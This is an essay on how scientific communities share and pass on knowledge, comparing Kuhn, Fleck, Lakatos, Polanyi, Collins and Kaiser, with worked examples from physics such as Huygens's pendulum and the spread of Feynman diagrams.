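Lorenzano considers Kuhn's paradigm equivalent in function to Fleck's thought style, and Kuhn's scientific community very close to Fleck's thought collective. Kuhn's definition of a community is stricter, however. For Fleck, any two people in conversation, such as a supervisor and a student, already form a collective. The members of Kuhn's communities have had a similar education, have read the same literature and are responsible for training their successors. He allowed for communities of many sizes, up to all natural scientists, but expected those that produce and check knowledge to have about a hundred members.

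Kuhn's matrix has nothing like the shared mood that Fleck described. The closest component is values, but these are standards that a scientist can state and defend. Kuhn mentioned personality only to explain why people with the same values disagree, whereas Fleck used shared feeling to explain why members of a group think alike.

Fleck and Kuhn also described change differently. Fleck's styles drift gradually, whereas Kuhn described periods of normal science, in which researchers extend accepted exemplars without questioning them, and revolutions, in which a community rebuilds some of its commitments. This contrast is easy to exaggerate. Lorenzano points out that Fleck's styles also have a classical period, when members see only facts that fit, and a later one when exceptions begin to appear. Kuhn said in his postscript that a revolution may involve fewer than twenty-five people and need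 not look like one to anyone else, so a historian studying the whole discipline could easily mistake a series of such revolutions for drift. But Kuhn also suspected that in every revolution scientists give up a statement they had treated as partly true by definition, which is a sharper break than anything in Fleck's account.

Fleck and Kuhn disagree most about the role of outsiders. Fleck thought specialists depend on the wider public for support and for much of their confidence. Kuhn thought only fellow specialists may judge a scientist's work, and that one of the strongest unwritten rules of science forbids appeals to heads of state or the general public. In his account, outside influence comes mainly from other scientists, as when a new instrument such as the electron microscope causes a crisis in a specialty that did not develop it. He conceded in his preface that he had said almost nothing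 about social and economic conditions, but he doubted that considering them would change his main conclusions. Fleck had used these conditions to help explain progress in syphilis research.

According to Lorenzano, Kuhn also objected in his foreword to Fleck's book that Fleck had treated the collective as a mind, with attributes that only an individual mind can have. The matrix avoids this problem because it consists of formulas, models, standards and solved problems that individuals learn.

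### Lakatos and the protected core

The philosopher Imre Lakatos published a rival account in the same volume as Masterman. He called his unit a research programme, which has a hard core of claims that its members have decided not to give up. When a prediction fails, they change one of the auxiliary assumptions that form a "protective belt" around the core. The core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravity.

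Members also have a partly worked-out plan for developing the programme, which Lakatos called its positive heuristic. In Lakatos's account, Newton began with a single point planet moving around a fixed sun. His own third law ruled this out, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, replaced the points with balls, made the balls spin, and let the planets attract one another. He had chosen each new problem because of a theoretical difficulty in the previous version, and he began to look more anxiously at the observations only after making these changes.

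Researchers with such a plan can keep finding problems for years without much help from experiments. Lakatos's Newtonians could list their core assumptions and explain why they shielded them from refutation. Kuhn's scientists, by contrast, learn much of what they share by practising on examples, and may be unable to state it. Lakatos also held that scientists may have to abandon a core once the programme stops predicting new facts.

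Lakatos's history is weaker evidence about what scientists know they are doing, because he wrote what he called rational reconstructions, which present past research as a series of reasonable decisions. In one of them, he discussed William Prout, who claimed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Lakatos wrote that Prout knew of many measurements that contradicted this claim and blamed impure samples, but admitted in a footnote that Prout had denied that any such measurements existed. Marignac, a later supporter, is a better example of someone who knew about the contrary evidence. In 1860 he accepted that the unfavourable experiments were exact, but argued that their methods might still be imperfect.

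According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos left whatever did not fit a rational reconstruction to a separate "external" history of psychological and social causes. That history would presumably include a student who accepts a research programme's hard core only because her supervisor does. Lakatos therefore had little to say about how newcomers come to accept a hard core.

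### Does the matrix explain agreement?

Kuhn proposed the disciplinary matrix to identify what the members of a community share that accounts for their easy communication and nearly unanimous judgments. If the term just means whatever accounts for these things, it explains nothing. The explanation therefore has to come from the matrix's components, three of which explain less than they first seem to.

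Kuhn pointed out that sharing the formula *f* = *ma* commits physicists only to letting one another write down the symbols and manipulate them mathematically. They could still disagree about how to apply the symbols to a moving object. Chemists cooperated without agreeing on the atomic model, and Einstein and Bohr disagreed despite their shared values. Most of the agreement among scientists must therefore come from exemplars, through which physicists learn what to count as a force or a mass in each situation.

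Kuhn came to a similar view while writing his book. *Kuhn's Paradigms*, by Kindi, quotes an interview in which he recalled trying to describe normal science in terms of the axioms and definitions that scientists agree on. He knew from his historical work that they did not agree on them, so he suggested that they share models of how to solve problems. He later regretted using "paradigm" for the whole tradition as well as for these models, and he dropped "disciplinary matrix" from his later writings. Kindi thinks he separated the two senses of "paradigm" too sharply, because researchers who follow the same exemplars establish a common practice, which grows into a tradition. If she is right, much of the matrix results from learning from the same exemplars, and a list of its contents describes the agreement without explaining its cause.

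An investigator could still use such a list to explain agreement if it let her make predictions. She would identify a group by its training and contacts, work out its matrix from its textbooks and exercises, and predict how its members will judge a problem new to them. For example, someone who knows how a group defines resistance can predict whether its members will report a change in the wire or a failure of Ohm's law. Kuhn illustrated the matrix with episodes from the history of physics and chemistry, but he did not test it this way. Without such a test, members may instead agree because they all revised their views after the same experiments, or because those who disagreed have left.

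## How solved problems teach researchers what counts as a problem

Physics students often report that they have read a chapter, understood all of it, and still cannot solve the problems at the end. Kuhn concluded that these students have not finished learning the theory, because they learn what physicists count as a force or a mass by solving problems. He thought philosophers were wrong to assume that students learn the theory and the rules for applying it from the text, and do the problems only for practice. If that were true, a student who understood the chapter should find the problems easy.

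A student stuck on an exercise usually gets past the difficulty when she notices that it resembles a problem she has already solved. She can then set up the equations in the same way, and only the calculation remains. Kuhn thought the main thing students gain from exercises is the ability to see such resemblances, which he called learned similarity relationships. Rouse (2002) compares this kind of understanding to a good mechanic's understanding of cars. The mechanic could state many truths about engines if asked, but her understanding lies mostly in knowing what to do with an engine.

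### One law, three equations

Kuhn's main example is Newton's second law, *f* = *ma*. He called it a law-sketch because physicists usually write a different version of it for each kind of problem.

For a stone in free fall, the force is its weight, *mg*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If *s* is the distance it has fallen after time *t*, the law becomes

*mg* = *m* d²*s*/d*t*²

For a simple pendulum, a small weight on a string of length *l*, the string keeps the weight on an arc. Only the part of gravity that acts along the arc changes its speed. When the string makes an angle θ with the vertical, that part is *mg* sin θ, and the law becomes

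*mg* sin θ = −*ml* d²θ/d*t*²

The minus sign is there because gravity pulls the weight back towards the lowest point.

Now put two weights in a row between two walls. A spring ties each weight to the nearer wall, and a third spring joins the weights to each other. This system needs two equations, and the one for the first weight is

*m*₁ d²*s*₁/d*t*² + *k*₁*s*₁ = *k*₂(*s*₂ − *s*₁ + *d*)

Here *k*₁ is the stiffness of the first weight's outer spring and *k*₂ is that of the joining spring. *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the distances each weight has moved from the point where its outer spring is slack, and *d* is the stretch of the joining spring when both weights are at those points.

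A student who knows only the formula *f* = *ma* could not derive these equations from it by algebra. She has to decide what to write for the force, which is constant for the stone, varies with the angle for the pendulum, and depends on the position of a second weight in the last case. Memorising a list of versions would not be enough, because she would still need to know which version suits which problem. Kuhn also pointed out that physicists often agree on the right version for a new problem when none of them has seen that version before.

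### From Galileo's slopes to Bernoulli's tank

Kuhn thought that scientists extend their knowledge the same way students acquire it, and he illustrated this with three solutions from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb back to its starting height on a second slope of any steepness. He learned to see a pendulum as a similar case, in which a weight falls along an arc and rises to the same height on the other side. In modern notation, a body moving at speed *v* can rise to a height of *v*²/2*g*.

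Christiaan Huygens wanted to know how a pendulum swings when its weight is spread out, as in a metal bar. A point near the pivot would swing faster by itself than a point farther down, but in a solid bar they have to swing together. Huygens treated the bar as many of Galileo's pendulums tied together and imagined cutting the ties in mid-swing. Each point would then rise as far as its speed could take it, but their common centre of gravity could rise only to the height from which it had fallen.

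Suppose a very light rod carries two equal weights, one metre and two metres from the pivot. When the rod turns at a rate ω, the weights move at speeds ω and 2ω. Cut loose, they would rise by ω²/2*g* and 4ω²/2*g*, so their centre of gravity would rise by the average, 2.5ω²/2*g*. The centre of gravity is 1.5 metres from the pivot. If a point one metre from the pivot has dropped a distance *c* since the start of the swing, the centre of gravity has dropped 1.5*c*. The rise must equal the drop:

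2.5ω²/2*g* = 1.5*c*

For a single weight on a thread of length *L*, the same reasoning gives *L*²ω²/2*g* = *Lc*. The two pendulums swing in time if *L* is 2.5/1.5, or about 1.67 metres. For any number of weights *m* at distances *r* from the pivot, the matching length is Σ*mr*²/Σ*mr*.

Daniel Bernoulli wanted to know how fast water leaves a hole in a tank, which does not look much like a pendulum. He treated the particles of water like the points of Huygens's bar. Suppose the tank is wide, the hole is small, and the hole is a depth *h* below the surface. In a very short time a small mass *m* of water flows out and the surface sinks slightly. If *M* is the mass of all the water, its centre of gravity falls by *mh*/*M*, just as if the mass *m* had moved from the surface to the hole. Now let every particle go its own way upwards. The water in the tank is hardly moving, but the water in the jet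 could rise by *v*²/2*g*, which would raise the centre of gravity by (*m*/*M*)*v*²/2*g*. If this rise equals the fall, then

*v*² = 2*gh*

Water leaves a hole one metre below the surface at about 4.4 metres per second, the speed a stone reaches after falling one metre.

Huygens and Bernoulli both relied on a principle that physicists of the time stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent." Kuhn observed that these words are almost useless to someone who has never seen the problems, because she would not know where to look for a descent or an ascent in a tank of water. The resemblance between the finished solutions, which Kuhn uses as evidence, shows how much a scientist can build on an earlier solution, but it reveals less about what Bernoulli was thinking when he found his own.

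### Ducks, geese and swans

Since scientific examples are complicated, Kuhn also described a small boy, Johnny, walking in a zoo with his father. Johnny can already recognise birds in general, and robins. His father points to a bird and says it is a swan. Johnny points to another and calls it a swan, but his father says it is a goose. Johnny gets the next swan right, then mistakes a duck for a goose, and his father corrects him. After a few more attempts, Johnny can identify all three as well as his father can.

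Johnny may be unable to define a swan, because nobody gave him a definition and he did not need one, but he has learned more than three names. He expects every bird of this sort to fall into one of three groups, with nothing halfway between a swan and a goose. He may also have learned that geese hiss and bite, and that swans are found near water. Kuhn counted all this as knowledge of nature, partly because Johnny could turn out to be wrong, perhaps when he sees unfamiliar birds in Australia.

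Kuhn suggested that the walk had changed how Johnny's brain processes what he sees. At first, differences among swans stood out as much as differences between swans and geese. By the end, the length and curve of the neck stood out more than other features. Kuhn was working on a computer program that would do something similar. It would represent each bird as a point in space and adjust its calculations until birds of the same kind lay close together and different kinds lay far apart. This could work only if the birds really fell into clusters and someone told the program at the start which ones belonged together. Johnny, too, depended on his father to label the three kinds. In Fleck's terms, the father's labels are an active element and the gap between swans and geese is a passive one.

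The story is a thought experiment and does not show how physicists learn. Kuhn himself doubted that people acquire much of their knowledge with so little help from general statements.

### From examples to framings

If students learn from examples in this way, they may also learn a framing that nobody ever states. The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers learn which situations are alike from a set of solved problems that others have chosen.
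2. Any such set makes some features prominent and leaves others unmarked.
3. A problem that turns on an unmarked feature does not look like a problem to people who learned from that set.

Suppose a naturalist wants to know whether the same swans return to a pond each winter. She has to tell individual swans apart by differences that Johnny has just learned to ignore. Her question is unlikely to occur to him, although no one has told him it is a bad one.

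### Could someone write down the rules?

If stated rules could replace the examples, students could read the rules and argue about them. Kuhn thought a philosopher could probably write rules that fitted everything a group had done so far, but that those rules might give the wrong result for the next case. His example was two definitions of resistance that differ at high voltage.

In Kuhn's example, a rule for identifying swans would draw a line around the swans Johnny has seen. If he draws it tightly, the next swan may fall outside it, although he can see that it is a swan. If he draws the lines around swans, geese and ducks so widely that they touch, he can name every possible bird, but the rule no longer reflects his knowledge that no birds fall between swans and geese. A line somewhere in the middle works for a while, but he may have to move it whenever he meets another swan. Kuhn accepted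 that Johnny would need a definition to separate swans from geese if he came across a series of birds that filled the gap between them.

Kuhn recalled that he came to this view only while writing *Structure*. In *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?*, Bird (2012) says that a draft from about April 1961 still had a chapter called "Normal Science as Rule-Determined", which Kuhn retitled before publication.

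Researchers in artificial intelligence later ran into the same difficulty in their practical work. In *Normal Science*, Nickles (2002) describes how Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, which relied on general rules and could handle only tightly defined problems. From the late 1960s, other programmers asked specialists for the rules they used in their fields. Some specialists could not supply any. Others gave rules that often looked like justifications made up afterwards and sometimes contradicted rules they had given for other problems. The programmers found it much easier to collect sample problems.

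In the 1980s and 1990s, programmers tried case-based reasoning. A case-based program stores solved problems, finds the one most like the new problem, and adapts its solution, much as lawyers work from precedents. Nickles, in *Kuhnian Puzzle Solving and Schema Theory*, reads Kuhn's early work as anticipating this approach. The programs show that reasoning from examples can work, but not that scientists reason this way. Critics add that the programs still rely on rules, hidden in the procedure for deciding which stored case is most similar, and the programs' designers concede that this is partly true.

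Kuhn accepted that the brain obeys physical laws, and denied only that scientists consult rules when they recognise a likeness. Nickles points out that knowing the laws of mechanics would hardly have helped the baseball player Willie Mays catch a fly ball. The argument about framings requires only that researchers cannot fully state what guides them, and the trouble programmers had with their specialists is good evidence for that. Researchers can still state part of what guides them, and Kuhn said that once people have noticed a resemblance, it is often worth asking what it consists in.

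### Perception or trained habit?

Kuhn compared a student looking for a resemblance between problems with a child looking for animals hidden in a drawing of clouds. Once the child finds them, she cannot stop seeing them. He thought this kind of recognition was perception, which he understood as an involuntary process in which we do not choose among alternatives and so cannot misapply a rule. He thought interpretation came afterwards. In a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible, a physicist sees the tracks of electrons, while a visitor sees droplets and has to interpret them.

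Kuhn admitted that talk of "seeing" electrons or electric currents was partly a metaphor and that he would eventually have to replace it. The philosopher Dudley Shapere objected that observation in a scientific experiment is not perception in the ordinary sense. Nickles agrees that Kuhn relied too much on perception. He says it seems naive to equate a boy learning to recognise swans with a graduate student learning to distinguish two states of an electron's spin.

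In Bird's more modest account, solved problems train habits of thought. A student who has applied a theory many times begins to make certain inferences automatically, much as a pianist who has practised a piece no longer has to think about each finger. Bird calls these inferences "quasi-intuitive connections" because they feel immediate even though they are learned. In his example, an Aristotelian who sees a moving object infers at once that something is causing the motion, whereas a Newtonian infers a cause only when the motion changes.

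To show how such habits work, Bird describes experts who can tell who painted a picture. After long study their judgment is almost instinctive, but they do better when they also examine the brushwork and pigments. The art historian Max Friedländer claimed to recognise a painter at a glance, but only about half of his attributions are still accepted. A researcher who dismisses a question at a glance may be no more reliable. She is also less likely to learn of a mistake, because perhaps no one will ever work on the question.

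Argument can do little to change recognition if it is perception, but if it is a habit, a researcher can slow down and examine the inference, though this may be difficult. Bird expects older scientists to have the most trouble, because they have relied on the same connections for longest. He also thinks a patient reader can learn to follow an unfamiliar author by getting to know that author's examples, and suggests that Kuhn did this when he read Aristotle. His account therefore supports the middle claim better than the strong one. Bird says it needs more evidence, though he can already cite experiments in which physics experts sort problems by the principle involved and beginners sort them by the objects mentioned.

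### What is an exemplar?

Nickles complains that Kuhn never said exactly what an exemplar is. Kuhn used the term both for a swan that helps a child learn what a word means and for a solved pendulum problem that gives a student a method to adapt. It is also unclear whether an exemplar is a mental representation or a skill that scientists practise. Nickles agrees with Rouse that it is often better to think of it as a skill, since exercises are meant to make students good at solving problems rather than to help them memorise solutions.

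Scientists may be able to forget the examples they learned from once those examples have trained their brains. Case-based programs tend to slow down as they store more cases, and human memory does not seem to store exact copies of past experiences. If the examples do fade, a framing would be harder to trace, because researchers could not easily list their examples to look for what the whole set leaves out, and might not know which ones formed their sense of what resembles what.

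Kuhn also assumed that students and experienced scientists work from the same exemplars. Nickles doubts this, because scientists at the frontier mostly use recent results from their own literature, and some of their models come from outside it. For example, the immunologist Niels Jerne realised that he could model the immune system on the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can recognise what they are looking for without already knowing it. The immune system has to recognise a seemingly unlimited variety of foreign molecules. Plato's puzzle was not part of biochemists' training, so Jerne's exemplars cannot have limited him to the similarities his teachers had shown him.

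### What a set of examples leaves out

Kuhn noted that everything resembles everything else in some respect, so a teacher who groups examples together has to favour some resemblances over others. It is less obvious that students then stop noticing the rest. Nickles finds a possible explanation in schema theory, a branch of psychology. A schema is an organised set of expectations about a familiar kind of situation, which people use to fill in some details by default. Someone who walks into a dentist's office assumes it has a ceiling. Similarly, a student who has solved fifty pendulum problems may assume that the string weighs nothing and the air does not slow the weight down. Her first textbook probably stated these assumptions, but by the fiftieth problem she may no longer notice that she is making them.

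The choice of examples adds to the effect. Nearly all of Kuhn's scientific exemplars are successes, but designers of case-based programs also store failures, and Johnny learned as much from his mistakes as from his correct answers. A student who sees only a method's successes has little idea of where it fails. In a field with few agreed solutions, such as alignment theory, newcomers may form their idea of a good problem from a handful of cases.

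But researchers sometimes find features in an exemplar that its author had not noticed. In 1900 Max Planck published a formula for the radiation from a hot body, reasoning within classical physics. Albert Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest came from much the same tradition, but they were interested in a different problem and misread his work as addressing it. They drew far more radical consequences from the formula, and Planck had trouble recognising their use of it. Shared exemplars evidently did not commit the three men to the same questions. Gentner, Ferguson and colleagues (1997) argue from Kepler's work that analogies can lead scientists to reorganise what they know, as well as draw their attention to particular features. Reasoning from examples can also help researchers notice what their training did not point out.

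### Overlooking a question or setting it aside

According to Nickles, scientists look for problems they can solve, which are usually the ones most like those they have already solved, so they never consider most other questions. They also recognise some questions within their field but leave them alone because no exemplar shows what a good answer would look like.

Researchers can recognize a problem even when they have no exemplar for solving it. Newton's followers had a law for how strongly bodies attract each other, but no explanation of why they do. They regarded this as a genuine problem and set it aside after failing for a long time to solve it. The lack of an exemplar discouraged them from working on it.

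Other questions depend more heavily on how people group things. Before Copernicus, astronomers did not group the earth with Mars, so they had no reason to ask how long the earth takes to go round the sun. Their grouping affected whether the earth's orbit seemed worth investigating, not whether they could imagine a moving earth. Ptolemy, the leading astronomer of antiquity, had considered that idea and argued against it.

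A natural phenomenon can also force researchers to attend to an unmarked feature. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a chemically coated screen glowing near a shielded cathode-ray tube. Rouse explains that Röntgen could not dismiss this as a curiosity, because physicists used such tubes in much of their research. If something was getting through the shielding, they did not understand their equipment and might have to reconsider earlier results. If the glow had appeared only in a rare setup, they could have worked around it without finding its cause, and Röntgen might not have discovered X-rays.

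Rouse thinks that scientists who work from different exemplars can usually understand one another's sentences and arguments but "cannot grasp the point of what the others are doing". If he is right, a researcher could explain what each word in an unfamiliar question means and still not see why anyone would spend a year on it.

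## Tacit knowledge and learning from a master

For students to learn from solved problems, a teacher has to choose the problems, show what a good solution looks like, and correct students who set them up badly. Polanyi was more interested in the teacher than Kuhn was. He thought that skilled people rely on tacit knowledge, which they can use without being able to state it fully, and that newcomers get it by working with someone who already has it.

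### Attending from one thing to another

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began with everyday skills. A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and may believe a wrong explanation. A batsman has to watch the ball, and will miss if he looks at his bat instead. Both rely on some things in order to attend to something else. Polanyi called the batsman's awareness of the ball focal and his awareness of the bat subsidiary.

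Learning can turn one kind of awareness into the other. A blindfolded person feeling her way with a stick first notices it jerking against her palm. As she learns what the jerks mean, she begins to feel the far end of the stick knocking against objects, and she now attends from the jerks to the objects. The change can also be reversed. When someone says the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, its meaning fades.

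Polanyi cited experiments to show that people can use clues they cannot identify. In one, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect a shock after those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were. Polanyi admitted that such studies covered only a narrow range of cases. Expecting a shock is also very different from judging whether a research question is worthwhile.

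Medical diagnosis, which Fleck also used as an example, is closer to research. A teacher can point to a patient and name the disease, but the student still has to work out what the teacher saw. Polanyi thought the student could do this only through her own effort.

He thought the clues could be analysed to some extent. Studying an athlete's movements can identify some parts of the skill, and the athlete may improve by examining those parts and then putting them back together. But the athlete cannot give them full attention while performing. If framings work the same way, a researcher can examine an assumption, but not while she is relying on it to think about something else.

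### Why an apprentice has to trust

An apprentice cannot judge a master's reasons, because she would need the master's skill to do so. Polanyi concluded that learning by example means submitting to authority, in a passage reprinted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*. The apprentice trusts the master's way of working before she can explain why it succeeds, and she can acquire his unstated rules only by imitating him "uncritically". Crawford, an interpreter of Polanyi, describes this trust as a moral relation between two people, and says its purpose is the apprentice's eventual independence.

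The same trust can lead students to adopt assumptions that nobody has examined. Suppose a supervisor always plots her data before analysing them, discards the first measurement of each day, and never asks why two of her instruments disagree by a constant amount. The first habit may be essential, the second may be a superstition, and the third may cause her to miss a discovery. Her student cannot tell which is which, so he copies all three. When his experiments work, he trusts them all more, although two may have contributed nothing.

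Polanyi thought science had a safeguard against this. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he wrote that scientists judge a contribution by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. The first two standards encourage conformity, but the third rewards dissent. Scientists teach the accepted view as a guide to a reality that novices can later investigate for themselves, which gives them "independent grounds for opposing" that view.

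Polanyi also described how firmly scientists apply the standard of plausibility. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms transferring up to a hundred electron volts of energy to a metal wire. The finding, if correct, would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi later judged that they had lost nothing by ignoring it. But they could have ignored a correct result just as easily, and he conceded that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good work. His safeguard depends on novices being able to check what they learned against the world, which theorists often cannot do.

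### Copying a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in a case where anyone could see whether the learner had succeeded. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory, which he called Origin, announced the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Earlier designs had worked only up to about half that pressure. The builders had to send an even electrical discharge through the gas without letting it collapse into an arc.

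In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) located seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to. He asked each for the names of others, then looked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and the literature. He interviewed members of all seven, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

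Nobody Harry Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Twice, scientists failed after learning from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. Another group made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

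Some of this happened because the laboratories competed with one another. One scientist told Collins that he gave visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of Origin said articles never contained enough for others to repeat the work. So the failure of written instructions does not show that nobody could have written down the missing knowledge.

In other cases the experts did not know what mattered. A scientist at Origin noticed that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people had thought insignificant. The electrodes led to the opposite mistake, when one laboratory handed on equations for their shape along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had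 used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of these lasers worked well. Collins estimated that sharing this information could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

The demand for precision is a small example of a mistaken assumption passed on with a skill. Scientists could discover the mistake by testing whether a laser with rough electrodes worked.

Trust also mattered between established experimenters. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) studied Western attempts to repeat twenty-year-old Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. According to Cardiff University, the Moscow group hung its crystals from Chinese silk thread greased with pig fat, a technique too subtle to describe fully. Researchers from Glasgow matched the results only after the two groups had come to trust each other and had exchanged visits.

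### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge by what prevents people from passing it on in words.

- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but have not. They may be keeping it secret, assume that everyone has it, or not realise that it matters.
- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work. A physicist can write down the equations for balancing a bicycle, but a beginner who reads them will still fall off.
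- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society's life. To ride through traffic, a cyclist has to know what drivers expect of her, which varies from place to place.

Taber (2013), reviewing the book, explains that Collins compared the people in a society to connected neurons in a brain, and individuals to parasites feeding on the society's knowledge. Collins described research similarly, telling Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that science is "more about learning a language or culture" than about transmitting separate pieces of information.

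A framing can contain both relational and collective knowledge. An assumption that a supervisor never mentions because everyone in her group shares it is relational. She might be able to state it if a visitor asked, much as Newton wrote down an assumption about motion that others had used. Knowing which new questions her colleagues will find promising is closer to collective knowledge. Their judgments change as they respond to one another's work, so a written list would soon be out of date. A newcomer could therefore read about a group's framing and still not know how its members would apply it next year.

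It is not always clear which kind of tacit knowledge is involved. According to Taber, Collins's collective tacit knowledge includes the craft knowledge that laboratories struggle to transfer without exchanging staff. But some of the knowledge the laser builders lacked was relational, since one sentence about banister rail would have solved their electrode problem. Kaiser's *Drawing Theories Apart* cites more basic criticisms. Stephen Turner asks how historians can show that knowledge caused anything if it is truly tacit, and Kathryn Olesko found that scientists had codified much of what others called tacit.

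### Joining in from the edge

Polanyi concentrated on one master and one apprentice. In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger looked at the whole group that a newcomer joins. They compared studies of midwives in Mexico, tailors in Liberia, navigators in the United States Navy, butchers, and members of Alcoholics Anonymous, and noticed how little formal teaching there was.

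Lave and Wenger called the way newcomers learn legitimate peripheral participation. Newcomers participate by doing some of the group's real work. Their participation is peripheral because their part is small at first and their mistakes do little harm. It is legitimate because members accept that they belong there and may watch and ask questions. Apprentice tailors in Liberia started by finishing and pressing clothes, and learned to cut the cloth much later, when they already knew what a good garment looked like. Some apprentice butchers in supermarkets, however, spent their days at a wrapping machine in a different room from the experienced cutters, so they could not watch them work.

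A doctoral student joins a research group in a similar way. She checks a calculation, sits in on meetings, and notices which suggestions interest people and which get no response. She can learn what counts as a good question without anyone intending to teach her. In his account of initiation, Fleck also treated learning as partly a process of becoming a member. Mentoring programmes in alignment research give some newcomers this kind of access to a group.

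In Lave and Wenger's account, newcomers do more than absorb what the group already thinks. They eventually replace the people they learn from, so they have their own interest in how the work develops. The crafts in the book also differ from theoretical research, where a mistaken approach may be much harder to recognise than a badly cut pair of trousers.

### Cambridge mathematicians read Einstein

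In *Masters of Theory* (2003) and earlier articles, the historian Andrew Warwick studied how theorists learned their trade. Nineteenth-century Cambridge students prepared for a highly competitive mathematics examination with private coaches, who drilled them in solving problems on paper. Kaiser credits Warwick with showing that passing on theoretical skill depended directly on such coaching, problem sets and written examinations.

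Warwick then asked what Cambridge graduates made of Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity. Ebenezer Cunningham, who had come top in the mathematics examination, read it as a contribution to a theory already taught at Cambridge. In that theory, matter consisted of electric charges in the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Cunningham extended Einstein's mathematics and saw no need to give up the ether. Norman Campbell, who had trained as an experimenter at the university's Cavendish Laboratory, thought relativity was a good reason to abandon the ether.

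The two men worked from the same theory but drew different questions from it, as the middle claim would predict. However, two readers are a small sample, and they may have had different interests before their training began. Both could understand the proposal to do without the ether, so their disagreement does not support the strong claim.

### How Feynman's diagrams spread

Kaiser studied more people. In the spring of 1948 Richard Feynman showed twenty-eight theorists a new way to do calculations in quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of electric and magnetic forces. When two electrons repel each other, they can exchange one or more photons, and a physicist has to add up all the possibilities. Feynman drew each possibility as a diagram that corresponded to one mathematical expression. A line stood for a moving particle, and a corner where lines met stood for an electron emitting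 or absorbing a photon.

Physicists could stop after a few diagrams because each extra photon multiplied an expression by about 1/137. Even so, there were nine diagrams for two photons, and theorists had often lost track of the terms before Feynman introduced his diagrams.

Hardly anyone at the meeting understood Feynman. Kaiser's *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* gives most of the credit for the diagrams' spread to Freeman Dyson, a young English theorist who had discussed them with Feynman for months. Dyson published step-by-step rules in 1949, before Feynman's own papers appeared. He also taught the method to eleven other junior theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he arrived in the autumn of 1948. They all worked in one crowded office because their new building was not ready. Most were postdocs, researchers in temporary posts after their doctorates, who soon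 took jobs elsewhere and taught their own students.

Kaiser traced the diagrams through the articles in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, from 1949 to 1954.

| What Kaiser counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Authors who used the diagrams | 114 |
| Share of diagrammatic articles by the Princeton postdocs or people they taught | More than four-fifths |
| Share of authors still in training when they began using the diagrams | More than 80 percent |
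| Share of diagrammatic articles with the detailed electrodynamic calculations for which Feynman designed the diagrams | Less than 20 percent |
| Share of diagrammatic articles on nuclear topics | More than half |

All but two of the authors outside Dyson's network had dealt directly with Feynman. Among first-time users, 37 percent were graduate students and 45 percent were postdocs, according to Kaiser's lecture slides (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2020). No textbook on the method appeared until 1955.

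Published rules were not enough for most people. Whole departments without contact with the network made no use of the diagrams for years. One of Dyson's first pupils advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to choose another dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody there could teach him the method. Kaiser also found that physicists usually began using the diagrams only after meeting people who used them. This is better evidence than the counts alone, although physicists who already wanted to learn the method had a reason to seek out such people.

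A small group in the Soviet Union learned to use Feynman diagrams from publications alone, while the Cold War prevented contact. They became competent at one way of calculating but did not pick up the more improvised uses that other groups were developing. Kaiser concluded that some of the skill could be learned from texts, and that users and non-users mostly preferred different tools rather than being separated by anything like Kuhn's incommensurability.

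### Keeping the skill and changing the framing

Feynman diagrams soon became popular for problems they did not suit. Nuclear particles interact so strongly that each additional exchange multiplies an expression by a number between 7 and 57, according to experiments, instead of by 1/137. The more complicated diagrams therefore matter most, and a physicist can never safely stop adding them. In 1951 Feynman warned Enrico Fermi not to believe any calculation of this kind that used a Feynman diagram.

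Theorists kept drawing Feynman diagrams but began using them for different purposes. At Columbia, Norman Kroll's students followed Dyson's rules and used the diagrams to organise long calculations. At Rochester, Robert Marshak and his students used them more as pictures, to track which new particles took part in which reactions. By the early 1960s, Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley was trying to base a new theory of nuclear particles on the diagrams. The theory was meant to replace quantum field theory, from which Dyson had derived the rules for drawing them.

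Kaiser says that with practice one can often tell from a physicist's diagrams where he trained, which supports the weak claim. The differences in what the groups calculated are closer to the middle claim, because mentors also chose which problems their students should learn to solve.

These groups show that a skill can be separated from the framing it was taught with. Chew kept the diagrams but rejected the theory that had given them their meaning, which suggests that learning to draw them had not made that theory impossible to question. But the people who changed the framing were mostly established theorists. Their students learned the diagrams together with their mentors' ideas about what the diagrams showed, rather than as a neutral technique to use as they chose.

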